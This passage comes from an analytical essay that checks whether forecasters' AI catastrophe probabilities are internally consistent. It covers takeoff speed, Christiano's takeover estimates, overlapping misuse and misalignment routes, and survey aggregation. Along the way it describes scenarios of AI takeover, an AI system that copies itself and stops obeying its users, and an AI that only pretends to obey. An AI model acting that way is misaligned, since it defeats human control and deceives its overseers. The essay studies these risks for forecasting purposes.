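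Subtracting one median date from another can misstate someone's takeoff speed, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median gap. Lifland's medians on AXRP were 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, yet his median for the gap between them was about 1.25 years. He explained that both stages have a small chance of taking very long. If two independent stages each take 1, 2 or 6 years with equal probability, the median is 2 years for each stage but 7 years for the two together. Subtracting the first stage's median from the combined median would give 5 years for the second stage, when its actual median is 2.

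The forecasts changed during 2026, mostly in their dates. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that its model now accounted for the time developers need to train a new AI before they can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the group's forecasters also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations, in case the model had missed other bottlenecks.

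The August update also clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Most headline estimates contain no such assumption. Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance if nobody slows AI down, and gives a 40% chance to a slowdown that would rule out a fast takeoff. The unconditional chance of a fast takeoff is then 0.6 × 30%, or 18%. If their headline estimate is 20%, using the 30% would cap the risk given a fast takeoff at 67% (20/30), but the correct 18% sets no limit because it is smaller than the headline estimate.

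### Alexander's estimates

Alexander is the best subject for a check because he published his takeoff odds and his headline estimate on the same day. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass the point of no return will want to eliminate the human population, and he uses that figure as his P(doom). The table applies the bound to his estimate of the gap between AGI and AI smarter than the top human geniuses.

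| Takeoff | Alexander's probability | Highest consistent chance of doom if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 80% |
| Under 4 years | 50% | 40% |
| Under 10 years | 75% | 27% |

These limits apply only if every slower takeoff is completely safe. If takeoffs of more than a year carry a 10% risk, the limit for those under a year drops from 80% to 50%.

Alexander doesn't say how likely doom is for each speed of takeoff, but he gives a related estimate. He thinks a very good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work would make doom 20 percentage points less likely than a mediocre team in a hurry. If every future had one of these two teams, an average risk of 20% would mean a risk between 0% and 20% with the good team and between 20% and 40% with the hurried one. So if a fast takeoff is dangerous only because it hurries the alignment team, its risk is at most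 40%. That is well below the 80% limit, so his estimates pass this test, though it is an easy one to pass.

His 20% headline would be inconsistent with his other estimates if "doom" included every permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He adds a 30% chance that, if the first AIs past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity, its potential will be permanently curtailed in some other way, such as by a regime with abhorrent values. If the 30% applies to the 80% of futures without elimination, the wider total is 20% + 24%, or 44%. If he meant 30 percentage points, it is 50%. Comparing the 20% headline with the 44% total would give a residual of −1.15, but the two describe different events. He also gives a 40% chance that life in 2100 will seem like utopia to the people living it, which is compatible with either total.

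Alexander thinks there is about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. He had settled on a catastrophe estimate of 20% before he thought a pause was realistic, so he considered cutting it to 12%, which is 60% of 20%. He decided against it for two reasons. Multiplying by 60% assumes that a pause removes all the risk, but he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the risk. It also assumes that a pause is equally likely in safe and dangerous worlds, but long timelines and warning shots make both a pause and successful alignment more likely.

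He admits that his real figure is probably a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it once he allows for one, and that he rounds both to 20%. The exact values matter. If he means 22% and 18%, the law of total probability gives the risk if there is a pause:

(18% − 0.6 × 22%) / 0.4 = 12%

Taken literally, two figures of 20% would mean that a pause does not change the risk. Alexander wonders whether he has become attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

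### Kokotajlo's estimates

The 50% in Kokotajlo's 2021 comment also conflicts with the headline estimate in his review of Carlsmith's report, though it roughly fits his step-by-step estimates there. He gave APS systems a 77% chance of becoming feasible by 2070 and put catastrophe at 65%. If this kind of catastrophe requires APS systems, its probability once they are feasible must be at least 65/77, or 84%. He had argued that early arrival was more dangerous than late arrival, so his figure for arrival by 2035 should be higher still, but he told Carlsmith 50%. His probabilities for the individual premises imply 57% once APS systems are feasible, which is much closer. He may have chosen a modest figure to persuade Carlsmith, or changed his mind between the comment and the review.

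He gave his recent headline estimate of 70% on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in July 2026, and some listeners took it as his probability of human extinction. Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, explains that the figure refers to a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, and that extinction is only one possible outcome.

Kokotajlo spoke to Rodriguez two weeks later about Plan A, his group's proposal for a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A amounts to a deliberately slow takeoff. Its authors give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Let *r* be the risk without Plan A. Then

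70% = P(Plan A) × 15% + [1 − P(Plan A)] × *r*

This makes *r* 73% if Plan A has a 5% chance and 84% if it has a 20% chance. Both values fit what Kokotajlo told Rodriguez, that under current conditions it was "more likely than not" that AI systems would turn on us. His estimates would have been inconsistent only if he had thought Plan A more than 35% likely, because the probability of a good outcome under Plan A would then have exceeded the 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe implied by his headline estimate.

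The match is approximate because the 5% to 20% comes from the authors as a group, and "total catastrophe" may not mean exactly the same thing as AI systems taking control. The 70% may also apply only to the world's current path. If so, allowing for Plan A would lower his overall estimate to between 59% and 67%.

None of this tests Kokotajlo's view of how long takeoff will last if nobody intervenes. The July interviews give a median of late 2028 for AI that fully automates AI research, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and 2029 for superintelligence, according to Hamamoto. The bound requires the odds of a fast or slow takeoff, which these dates don't provide. If Kokotajlo gave a slow takeoff a 50% chance, for example, a 70% headline estimate would imply at least a 40% chance of catastrophe given a slow takeoff.

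### When half the numbers are missing

Lifland has published detailed takeoff odds, but his headline estimate of 35% to 40% for any AI-caused existential catastrophe dates from *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* in 2022. The two are more than three years apart, so they can't be checked against each other without a newer headline estimate. The old one wouldn't constrain much anyway, because a 35% total leaves room for a takeoff that is 30% likely to be certain to end in catastrophe.

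The estimates that Scribner collected in September 2026 include Musk's 20%, Amodei's 10% to 25% and Hinton's 10% to 20%, but no takeoff odds. Each man could still believe that a fast takeoff would almost certainly be fatal, as long as he thought one was unlikely enough. We can infer much from a headline estimate alone only if it is extreme. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts doom at 99.99%, which leaves one chance in 10,000 of any other outcome. If he thinks there is even a 1% chance of a slow takeoff, he must think a slow takeoff is at least 99% likely to end in doom.

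Filling such gaps with someone else's estimates can mislead. Multiplying Lifland's 30% for a takeoff under a year by Kokotajlo's 70% gives 21%, slightly more than Alexander's entire headline estimate. But Kokotajlo's 70% isn't conditional on a fast takeoff, and Lifland measures takeoff between different milestones from Alexander's. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones. That could justify borrowing a date from Lifland when Alexander hasn't given one, but not replacing the takeoff odds Alexander worked out himself or borrowing Kokotajlo's view of the danger, which is far more pessimistic than his own.

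Even colleagues' numbers are easy to mix up. Lifland told AXRP that the front page of the group's forecasting model originally showed results with his settings. Journalists reported them as Kokotajlo's, although the graphs were labeled as Lifland's.

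## Do the risks from misalignment, misuse and other routes add up to the total?

Forecasters can also divide possible futures by what goes wrong. For example, AI systems might seize control, or people might use them to kill on a huge scale. Few people publish a probability for each route, but Paul Christiano did in 2023. People often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and his answer depended on what they meant by that.

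### Christiano's three totals

Each of Christiano's three main estimates is a sum of smaller ones. By "powerful AI" he means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Parts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 15% by AI that humans build + 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later | 22% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 11% because of a takeover + 9% for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 20% |
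| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 22% takeover + 9% mass death without takeover + 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia | 46% |

Christiano's figures of 22%, 20% and 46% are for overlapping events, so they can differ without his having changed his mind. They are consistent once we split the events into mutually exclusive outcomes.

| Takeover? | Most humans die? | Future irreversibly bad? | Chance |
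|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 11% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 9% |
| No | No | Yes | 15% |
| No | No | No | 54% |

Each column's total is the sum of the rows with a "yes" in that column. Adding two totals together is a mistake because it counts any row with a "yes" in both columns twice. The totals for takeover and mass death add up to 42%, for example, but the chance of at least one of them is 31%, because both totals include the 11% in the first row.

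The 46% depends on two assumptions that Christiano doesn't state. His 7% is for a takeover "some day further down the line", which could be more than ten years after powerful AI. If all of those takeovers came after the ten years, and nothing irreversible happened before them, the ten-year total would be 39%. He also counts every case of mass death as irreversible, although a civilisation that loses most of its people might recover. If half of the 9% were recoverable, the total would fall from 46% to 41.5%.

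The remaining 54% includes bad futures as well as good ones. One reader pointed out that a dictator kept alive by AI might rule for a thousand years and then fall, which would be terrible but not irreversible.

Christiano warned against reading much into the exact figures, saying he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence. The odds at 66% are nearly four times those at 33%, a difference of 1.4 in log-odds, so a residual of that size between numbers he gave on different days would mean little. He also said that only the 15% had much to do with his job.

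### His figures in 2026

Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, in a footnote to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). In 2023 he had also put the risk of a takeover by AI that humans build at 15%, but with no time limit. If he still held the 2023 figure, he would have to believe that no risk remains after the three years end in September 2029. More likely, he has become more pessimistic since 2023.

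In November he gave two higher figures about a week apart. In a lecture quoted in Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (2026), he gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misalignment would leave people dead, enslaved or hit by collateral damage within a year. In a later podcast interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he called the chance of an AI takeover in the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The 20% covers a wider event, since failed takeover attempts by AI systems could still do great damage. The two figures are consistent if he puts the chance of a misalignment disaster that stops short of a takeover at about 10%.

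The rise from 4% to 10% may be smaller than it looks. In log-odds, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so his September figure would also fit his November wording. He does seem to have changed his mind somewhat, because his reasons, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, include hundreds of new mathematical results by AI.

A consistency check can also help settle what Christiano meant. In the lecture he put a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast as they can. Wilkins introduces this as a risk over the next year or so, while EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives it three years, assuming that AI companies take no proactive steps. Christiano told Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow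 down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a takeover within the year can't be more likely than that. So three years is the better reading, unless building AI as fast as possible would bring superintelligence much sooner than the path he described to Patel.

He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. If control fails half the time, the risk of a takeover within the year is half of a third, or 17%. This fits his statement that the risk is "significantly more than" 10% if developers go full speed ahead.

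All of these 2026 estimates are about misaligned AI. They leave out people's misuse of AI and the other routes on his 2023 list, so we can't use them to work out what the 46% would be now.

### When one disaster has two causes

Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from bad actors with powerful AI to systems that escape human control. The probabilities of these paths add up to the total only if no disaster belongs to more than one path, and some do. For instance, a criminal gang might use an AI system to attack banks, then find that the system has copied itself elsewhere and no longer obeys them.

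Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that someone seriously misuses an advanced AI system. She also thinks the chance that a system escapes control is 30% if such misuse happens and 5% if it doesn't.

| What happens | Chance | Catastrophe if it happens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, and the system escapes | 6% | 50% | 3.0% |
| Escape without misuse | 4% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Misuse without escape | 14% | 10% | 1.4% |
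| Neither | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 100% | | 6.4% |

This forecaster would give 4.4% for catastrophes involving misuse and 5% for those involving loss of control. The two add up to 9.4%, almost 50% more than the correct total, because both include the 3% in the first row. Assuming that the two routes are independent only lowers the figure to 9.2% (1 − 0.956 × 0.95), because two independent risks of about 5% would almost never coincide, whereas here one often causes the other.

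The forecaster can avoid this by deciding where the mixed cases belong. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* separates "misuse risks", which come from human decisions and actions, from "accident risks" such as a takeover by misaligned AI. The gang's runaway system involves both. Counting mixed cases as misuse gives 4.4% for misuse and 2% for loss of control, while counting them as loss of control gives 1.4% and 5%. The total is 6.4% either way, but a reader who added the larger figure from each version would get 9.4% again.

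A nuclear war fought to stop a country from building superintelligence can count as both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of ending civilisation and nuclear war a 4% chance may have included such a war in both estimates. If it accounts for 1 percentage point of each, and nothing else overlaps, the combined risk is 13%, not 14%.

Coups are harder to classify because one that begins as misuse can become an AI takeover. If a small group used obedient AI to seize power permanently, this would be misuse under the Center on Long-Term Risk's definition. On Christiano's 2023 list, it would come under the 15% for other bad futures if most people survived, and under the 9% for mass death if they didn't. But the new rulers might later lose control of their AI, and if the AI was only pretending to obey, the coup was an AI takeover from the start. Suppose there is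 a 5% chance of an irreversible coup, that 40% of such regimes eventually lose control, and that there is an 8% chance of an AI takeover without any coup. The total chance of an AI takeover is then 10%. Adding the 5% for coups would give 15%, but this counts the 2% chance of a coup that leads to a takeover twice, so the combined risk is 13%.

### Risks that rise and fall together

Two routes can also be correlated when they lead to separate disasters. One of Carlsmith's anonymous reviewers, the computer scientist who gave most probabilities as inequalities, objected that his report neglected the correlation between misuse and misalignment catastrophes. Weak regulation and careless companies would make both more likely.

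The table shows how much this matters for a pessimist and for an optimist whose estimates are all a tenth as large. It assumes that governments are equally likely to handle AI well or badly, and that the two risks are independent of each other in either case.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, if governments do well / badly | 10% / 70% | 1% / 7% |
| Misuse, if governments do well / badly | 10% / 50% | 1% / 5% |
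| Misalignment overall | 40% | 4% |
| Misuse overall | 30% | 3% |
| Total if we simply add them | 70% | 7.0% |
| Total if we assume independence | 58% | 6.9% |
| Correct total | 52% | 6.8% |

The optimist can ignore the correlation, because two small risks rarely occur together even when the same failures drive both. For the pessimist, adding the risks overstates the total by 18 percentage points. Overlap like that in the gang example matters even when the risks are small, because adding them counts the same disaster twice.

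The reviewer also suggested that human misuse might provide a warning. A smaller attack carried out with AI could frighten governments into controlling the technology, which would make a later takeover less likely. The two routes would then coincide less often than if they were independent, and the total would be closer to the sum of their probabilities. But someone who expects this should also lower their estimate for misalignment, so their estimate of the total could rise or fall.

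### Which route do experts expect?

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was that this had happened through each of five scenarios or in some other way. The averages below come from a later breakdown of the results.

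| Scenario | What happens | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Influence-seeking AI | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and humans lose all of theirs | 16% |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence | 18% |
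| War or misuse | People cause the catastrophe, in a war that AI made worse or by deliberately misusing AI | 26% |
| Other | | 25% |

In the survey's summary, the average for each of the five scenarios was between 15% and 18%. War and misuse were separate options, so their averages should total at least 30%, which would bring the whole table to about 105%. Either one of the published figures is wrong or some researchers' answers didn't add up to 100%.

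Clarke, Carlier and Schuett tried to stop the scenarios from overlapping. "Easy-to-measure goals" excluded any case in which either of the other two AI scenarios also occurred, and "misuse" excluded misuse in a war that wouldn't have happened without AI. Their descriptions don't specify which scenario includes a misused system that goes on to take over, and one of the three researchers acknowledged problems with keeping the scenarios separate.

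They also defined an AI catastrophe broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader noticed that this counts a nuclear war in 2050 as "due to AI" if a well-behaved AGI would have prevented it but nobody had built one. They replied to the reader that they had meant to include such cases but weren't sure the respondents had understood this.

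The researchers disagreed widely. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, yet 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The median respondent gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI a combined share of 50%, while the separate medians for those scenarios add up to at most 37.5%. The two totals can differ because medians, unlike averages, needn't add up across a group.

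These shares are conditional on a catastrophe happening, so we have to multiply them by an estimate of the total risk before comparing them with anyone's estimate for a single route. If a researcher puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% and attributes half of it to misaligned AI, the risk from misaligned AI is 10%. If the same researcher had put that risk at 15% elsewhere, for the same event and deadline, at least one of the three numbers would have to change.

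Newer surveys are less useful for this purpose. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a single probability covering both extinction and permanent disempowerment. They considered separate routes only when saying where effort should go. Forty-three wanted more effort to go into preventing people from seizing power with AI, while the group on average leaned slightly towards less effort on misaligned AI. These answers don't show which risk they think is more likely, since people may favour a cause because others have neglected it.

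The MIT FutureTech and University of Queensland experts gave separate probabilities for dangerous AI capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and false information. If all three probabilities came from one person, the chance of at least one of these harms by 2030 would be between 21.5% (the largest of the three) and 55.3% (their sum). The harms overlap, because a serious cyberattack by an AI system would probably involve dangerous capabilities.

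### Narrow and wide totals

Lifland gives a 30% chance of a catastrophe that fits Carlsmith's premises and a 35% to 40% chance of any catastrophe involving AI. The difference is not his estimate for misuse, because it also covers misaligned systems that don't fit the premises, and because the 30% could include some misuse, such as a terrorist releasing a power-seeking system that then takes over.

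Dividing a narrow total by a wide one shows how much of a person's worry is about misaligned AI.

| Source | Narrow total | Wide total | Narrow as a share of wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, 2022 | 30% | 35–40% | 75–86% |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | 46% | 48% |
| Median researcher in the 2020 survey | – | – | 50% |

For Bentham's Bulldog, who gives 2.6% to misalignment and about 8% to other routes, the share is between a quarter and a third.

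The shares don't measure quite the same thing. Christiano's wide total includes futures that people ruin by driving themselves crazy or making unwise commitments during a period of rapid change, which Lifland may not have had in mind. But the shares differ enough that applying one forecaster's ratio to another's estimate is risky. Extending Carlsmith's 5% to cover every route gives about 6% or 7% with Lifland's ratio and more than 10% with Christiano's. Carlsmith has endorsed neither ratio, so these results can't show that he contradicted himself.

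### Taking the largest route instead

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for judging the risks of a particular AI system. It adapts methods that engineers have long used to combine the many routes to failure in nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Within each route, assessors multiply conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They then place the route in one of nine likelihood bands and one of six severity bands, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

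The framework reports the highest risk level among the routes rather than adding them together, so that milder routes can't lower the overall rating. Its hazard categories overlap on purpose because real AI risks seldom fit into just one, so adding them up would count some risks twice.

The total risk is at least as high as the probability of the most likely route, and it can be much higher. Ten mutually exclusive routes at 3% each would each fall below the framework's top likelihood band, which starts at odds of 1 to 10, but their total of 30% is well inside it. Christiano's four bad outcomes range from 9% to 15%, so using only the largest would give 15% instead of his total of 46%.

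For routes that overlap, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events and their causes that give each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes. The example of the gang's AI system amounts to a small Bayesian network, in which escape depends on misuse and catastrophe depends on both. It produced a total of 6.4% without anyone having to decide whether a mixed case counted as misuse or loss of control. But the forecaster had to estimate how much more likely a system is to escape if someone misuses it, and Christiano's list doesn't include that estimate.

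## Can a group's numbers clash when each member's are consistent?

In the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers, the medians for the three scenarios with misaligned AI added up to less than the median for all three combined. One person who gave those answers would be contradicting themselves, but a group can produce them even if every member is consistent, because the median answers to different questions can come from different people.

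### Two small groups

Suppose Anna, Boris and Clara each estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe through misalignment and through misuse, and treat the two routes as mutually exclusive.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Boris | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Clara | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Mean | 3.67% | 3.67% | 7.33% |

Each person's row adds up, but the route medians sum to 2% while the median total is 10%. Anna and Boris each worry about a different route and dismiss the other, so Clara has the middle answer on both routes even though her total is the lowest. Treating the medians as one person's estimates would give a residual of 1.7, almost twice Kokotajlo's, even though nobody in the group made a mistake.

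The means add up, apart from rounding, but multiplying them can give the wrong answer. For example, Dev might think a fast takeoff is very likely but fairly safe, while Elsa thinks it is unlikely but very dangerous.

| | Fast takeoff | Doom if takeoff is fast | Fast takeoff and doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Elsa | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Mean | 50% | 50% | 9% |

They agree that the chance of a fast takeoff that ends in doom is 9%. Multiplying their average answers gives 25%, because it combines some of Dev's confidence in a fast takeoff with some of Elsa's fear of one. The difference is the covariance, which measures whether people who give a high answer to one question also tend to give a high answer to the other:

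mean of products = product of means + covariance

In this example, 9% = 25% − 16%. Multiplying the averages can also give a result that is too low. If Dev had answered 90% to both questions and Elsa 10% to both, their products would be 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%, but multiplying the averages would still give 25%.

We can divide the average chance that both events happen by the average chance of the scenario to get a conditional probability that fits the group's other averages. For Dev and Elsa, that is 9% divided by 50%, or 18%. This weights each person's conditional estimate by how likely they think the scenario is, so Dev's 10% counts nine times as much as Elsa's 90%.

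### What carries over from members to the group

Some of the checks still work on medians. If every member thinks extinction is no more likely than existential catastrophe, the median for extinction can't be higher than the median for existential catastrophe. Replacing each person's extinction estimate with their existential catastrophe estimate never lowers an estimate, so it can't lower the median. If a survey's medians break this rule and the same people answered both questions, at least one person's answers were inconsistent.

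The arithmetic mean of several consistent sets of probabilities is also consistent, as long as we average the probabilities of whole events (such as "a fast takeoff that ends in doom") and then calculate the conditional probabilities from those averages.

Forecasters often use geometric means instead. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. Forecasters can apply it to the probabilities directly, or apply it to the odds and convert the result back to a probability. Taking the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to averaging the log-odds.

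| Way of combining answers | A part never exceeds the whole | An event and its complement sum to 100% | Exclusive routes add up | Steps multiply out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Arithmetic mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds | Yes | Yes | No | No |

For Dev and Elsa, the geometric mean of probabilities is 30% for each step, and their product is the correct 9%. But the same method also gives 30% for no fast takeoff, so the chances of a fast takeoff and of no fast takeoff sum to only 60%. The geometric mean of odds gives 50% for each, so those chances sum to 100%, but the product of the two steps is 25% again. This method also fails to preserve totals across routes. If one person gives 10% and 1% for two exclusive routes and another gives 1% and 10%, both have a total of 11%, but the geometric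 mean of odds gives 3.2% for each route, or 6.5% in all.

No rule can pass all four tests if it treats everyone's answers alike and keeps any estimate that everybody shares. For an event and its complement to sum to 100%, the rule has to combine Dev's 90% and Elsa's 10% into 50%, because switching to the complement only swaps their two answers. It has to do the same for the second step, so the product is 25%, although Dev and Elsa both put it at 9%.

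### Good Judgment's superforecasters

Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for its six premises. Twenty-one of them, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, answered separately in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined. The final figures are the medians of everyone's latest answers in May 2023.

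| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecaster median, September 2022 | Superforecaster median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.89% | 0.21% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
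| Residual | −0.03 | −1.1 | +1.6 |

The superforecasters' final medians are higher than Carlsmith's values for the first three premises and much lower for the last three. Their median probability is 10% that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, but only 5% that such damage leads to the disempowerment of humanity.

The May 2023 answers would be contradictory if they came from one person. The probabilities for the first five premises multiply to 0.5%, so the total couldn't reach 1% even if disempowerment were certain to be an existential catastrophe. But three consistent forecasters could produce exactly these medians. For example, they could all give 80%, 90% and 58% for the first three premises and answer the others as follows.

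| | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total for all six premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 25% | 24% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Forecaster B | 60% | 5% | 80% | 1.0% |
| Forecaster C | 10% | 1% | 20% | 0.008% |
| Median | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1.0% |

The product of the premise medians fell from 0.89% to 0.21% between the two rounds, while the median total rose from 0.3% to 1%. A reader would conclude from the premises alone that discussion had made the group about four times more optimistic, but from the totals alone that it had made the group about three times more pessimistic. The group's membership also changed, so neither conclusion may describe how any individual's view changed.

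### What the individual answers show

Good Judgment published each forecaster's answers for September 2022, so we can check them individually. Of the 21 forecasters, 13 gave a total that matches the product of their premise probabilities, allowing for rounding. Two more gave only an upper limit for the total, and their products fall within it. One answered "20% or around 0%", which is too ambiguous to test. The other five gave totals that don't match their products.

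| Forecaster | Product | Stated total | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% | +6.6 |
| AI expert 9 | 0.41% | 15% | +3.8 |
| AI expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% | +3.0 |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% | +0.6 |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% | −0.3 |

Experts 4 and 9 have the largest gaps in both percentage points and log-odds. Each gave a total equal to their own answer for disempowerment, 5% and 15% respectively. They may have answered that question with their overall chance of disempowerment, in which case multiplying counts the earlier premises twice.

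Expert 10 gave two sets of answers, for two definitions of strategic awareness, and the figures above are averages of the two. Averaging can create a gap even within one person's forecasts, but it can't explain all of this gap, because two consistent sets of answers with these averages would have a mean total of at most about 0.03%.

The totals only partly answer the survey's question about whether people's products differed from their direct estimates, because people whose totals match probably got them by multiplying their estimates for each step. In four of the five cases where the two differ, the stated total is higher than the product. We would expect this if splitting a catastrophe into steps lowers estimates, but the evidence is weak because two of the four appear to come from misreading a question.

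The group's residual in September comes mainly from multiplying medians, not from these five people's answers. If we instead multiply each person's own answers and take the median of the results, leaving out the three who gave no definite total, we get 0.2%. This is close to the stated 0.3% and well below the 0.89% from multiplying the medians.

The product of the medians is too high because most forecasters gave a low probability to at least one premise, but they differed on which one. Expert 8 gave 100% for alignment difficulty and 0.001% for high-impact failures. Non-expert 3 gave 60% for high-impact failures but 5% for alignment difficulty and 1% for disempowerment. Non-expert 2 gave only a 5% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. Each low answer reduces that forecaster's overall estimate, but the medians for the individual premises don't reflect most of these answers.

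In May 2023 the stated total was above the product of the medians, so this explanation can't account for the gap in that round. Good Judgment published only medians for that round. The gap could come from people who combined a low answer on one premise with a high answer on another, as forecasters A and B do, or from answers like those of experts 4 and 9.

The choice of average matters as much as whether the answers are consistent. The arithmetic mean of the 21 products from September is about 1.4%, twelve times their median of 0.12%. Three forecasters account for about nine-tenths of that mean.

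### AGI by 2070 and catastrophe by 2200

Good Judgment also asked how likely AGI was to exist by certain years. The medians were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, which rise with the deadline as they should. The 40% need not conflict with the 80% for APS systems by 2070, because the two questions differ in two ways. An APS system has to beat the best humans only at some powerful tasks, and the timelines premise requires only that building one is possible and affordable, while the AGI question requires that AGI exists.

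Taken as one person's views, the medians imply that APS systems are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them in 80% × 90%, or 72%, of futures. AGI exists by 2070 in only 40%, so at least 32% of futures must have feasible APS systems and strong incentives to build them but no AGI. That is possible if the systems are good at strategy or hacking and poor at much else, or if regulation holds developers back. Carlsmith accepted that the two figures were technically compatible and left open whether the definitions justified so large a gap.

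A further question concerned the chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control of it drives humanity extinct or drastically curtails its potential by 2200. The median was 6%, six times the 1% for Carlsmith's premises, but much of that difference comes from assuming AGI exists. Multiplying 6% by the 40% chance of AGI gives 2.4%. The remaining difference may come from the later deadline, which allows 130 more years for a catastrophe, from the inclusion of any loss of control, even in cases that bypass one of Carlsmith's premises, or from both.

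So the 6% and the 1% don't conflict. The 0.2% product is harder to reconcile with the 6%, because more than nine-tenths of the 2.4% would have to come after 2070 or in ways the premises don't cover. But 0.2% is only a product of medians and may not be anyone's estimate, so the 1% better reflects what the typical superforecaster believed.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

If multiplying averages is unreliable, one can instead look at the whole spread of answers. Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, using a survey of 42 readers of online forums about AI risk. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is built.

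The survey adapted Carlsmith's premises to the fund's question. It assumed that AGI is invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately order an AI to do something catastrophic. Respondents gave a probability for each of the six resulting steps and then a direct estimate of the risk.

| | All 42 respondents | 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
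| Product of the average answers to each step | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average direct estimate | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Residual | +0.27 | +0.42 |

Bates took the similarity as a sign that people's answers were "quite internally valid". But these figures are group averages (geometric means of odds), which can match even when individual respondents' answers are inconsistent. If we multiply each respondent's six answers first and then average the products in the same way, the result is about 2.3%, against an average direct estimate of 23.2%.

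We learn more about the respondents from this comparison, because averaging in log-odds also averages their residuals. The average residual is logit(0.232) − logit(0.023), or about 2.6, so the average respondent's direct odds were roughly 13 times the odds implied by their own steps. The figure is approximate because some people skipped questions, and a few respondents with tiny products could account for much of the gap. Still, the group's numbers look consistent here, while many members' own numbers probably aren't.

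For the simulation, Bates picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. One result might combine a pessimist's view of alignment with an optimist's view of whether AI could overpower humanity. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The essay's headline figure was the geometric mean of odds, 1.6%.

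The results cluster near zero because one low answer makes the product small and no later answer can raise it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the product unchanged.

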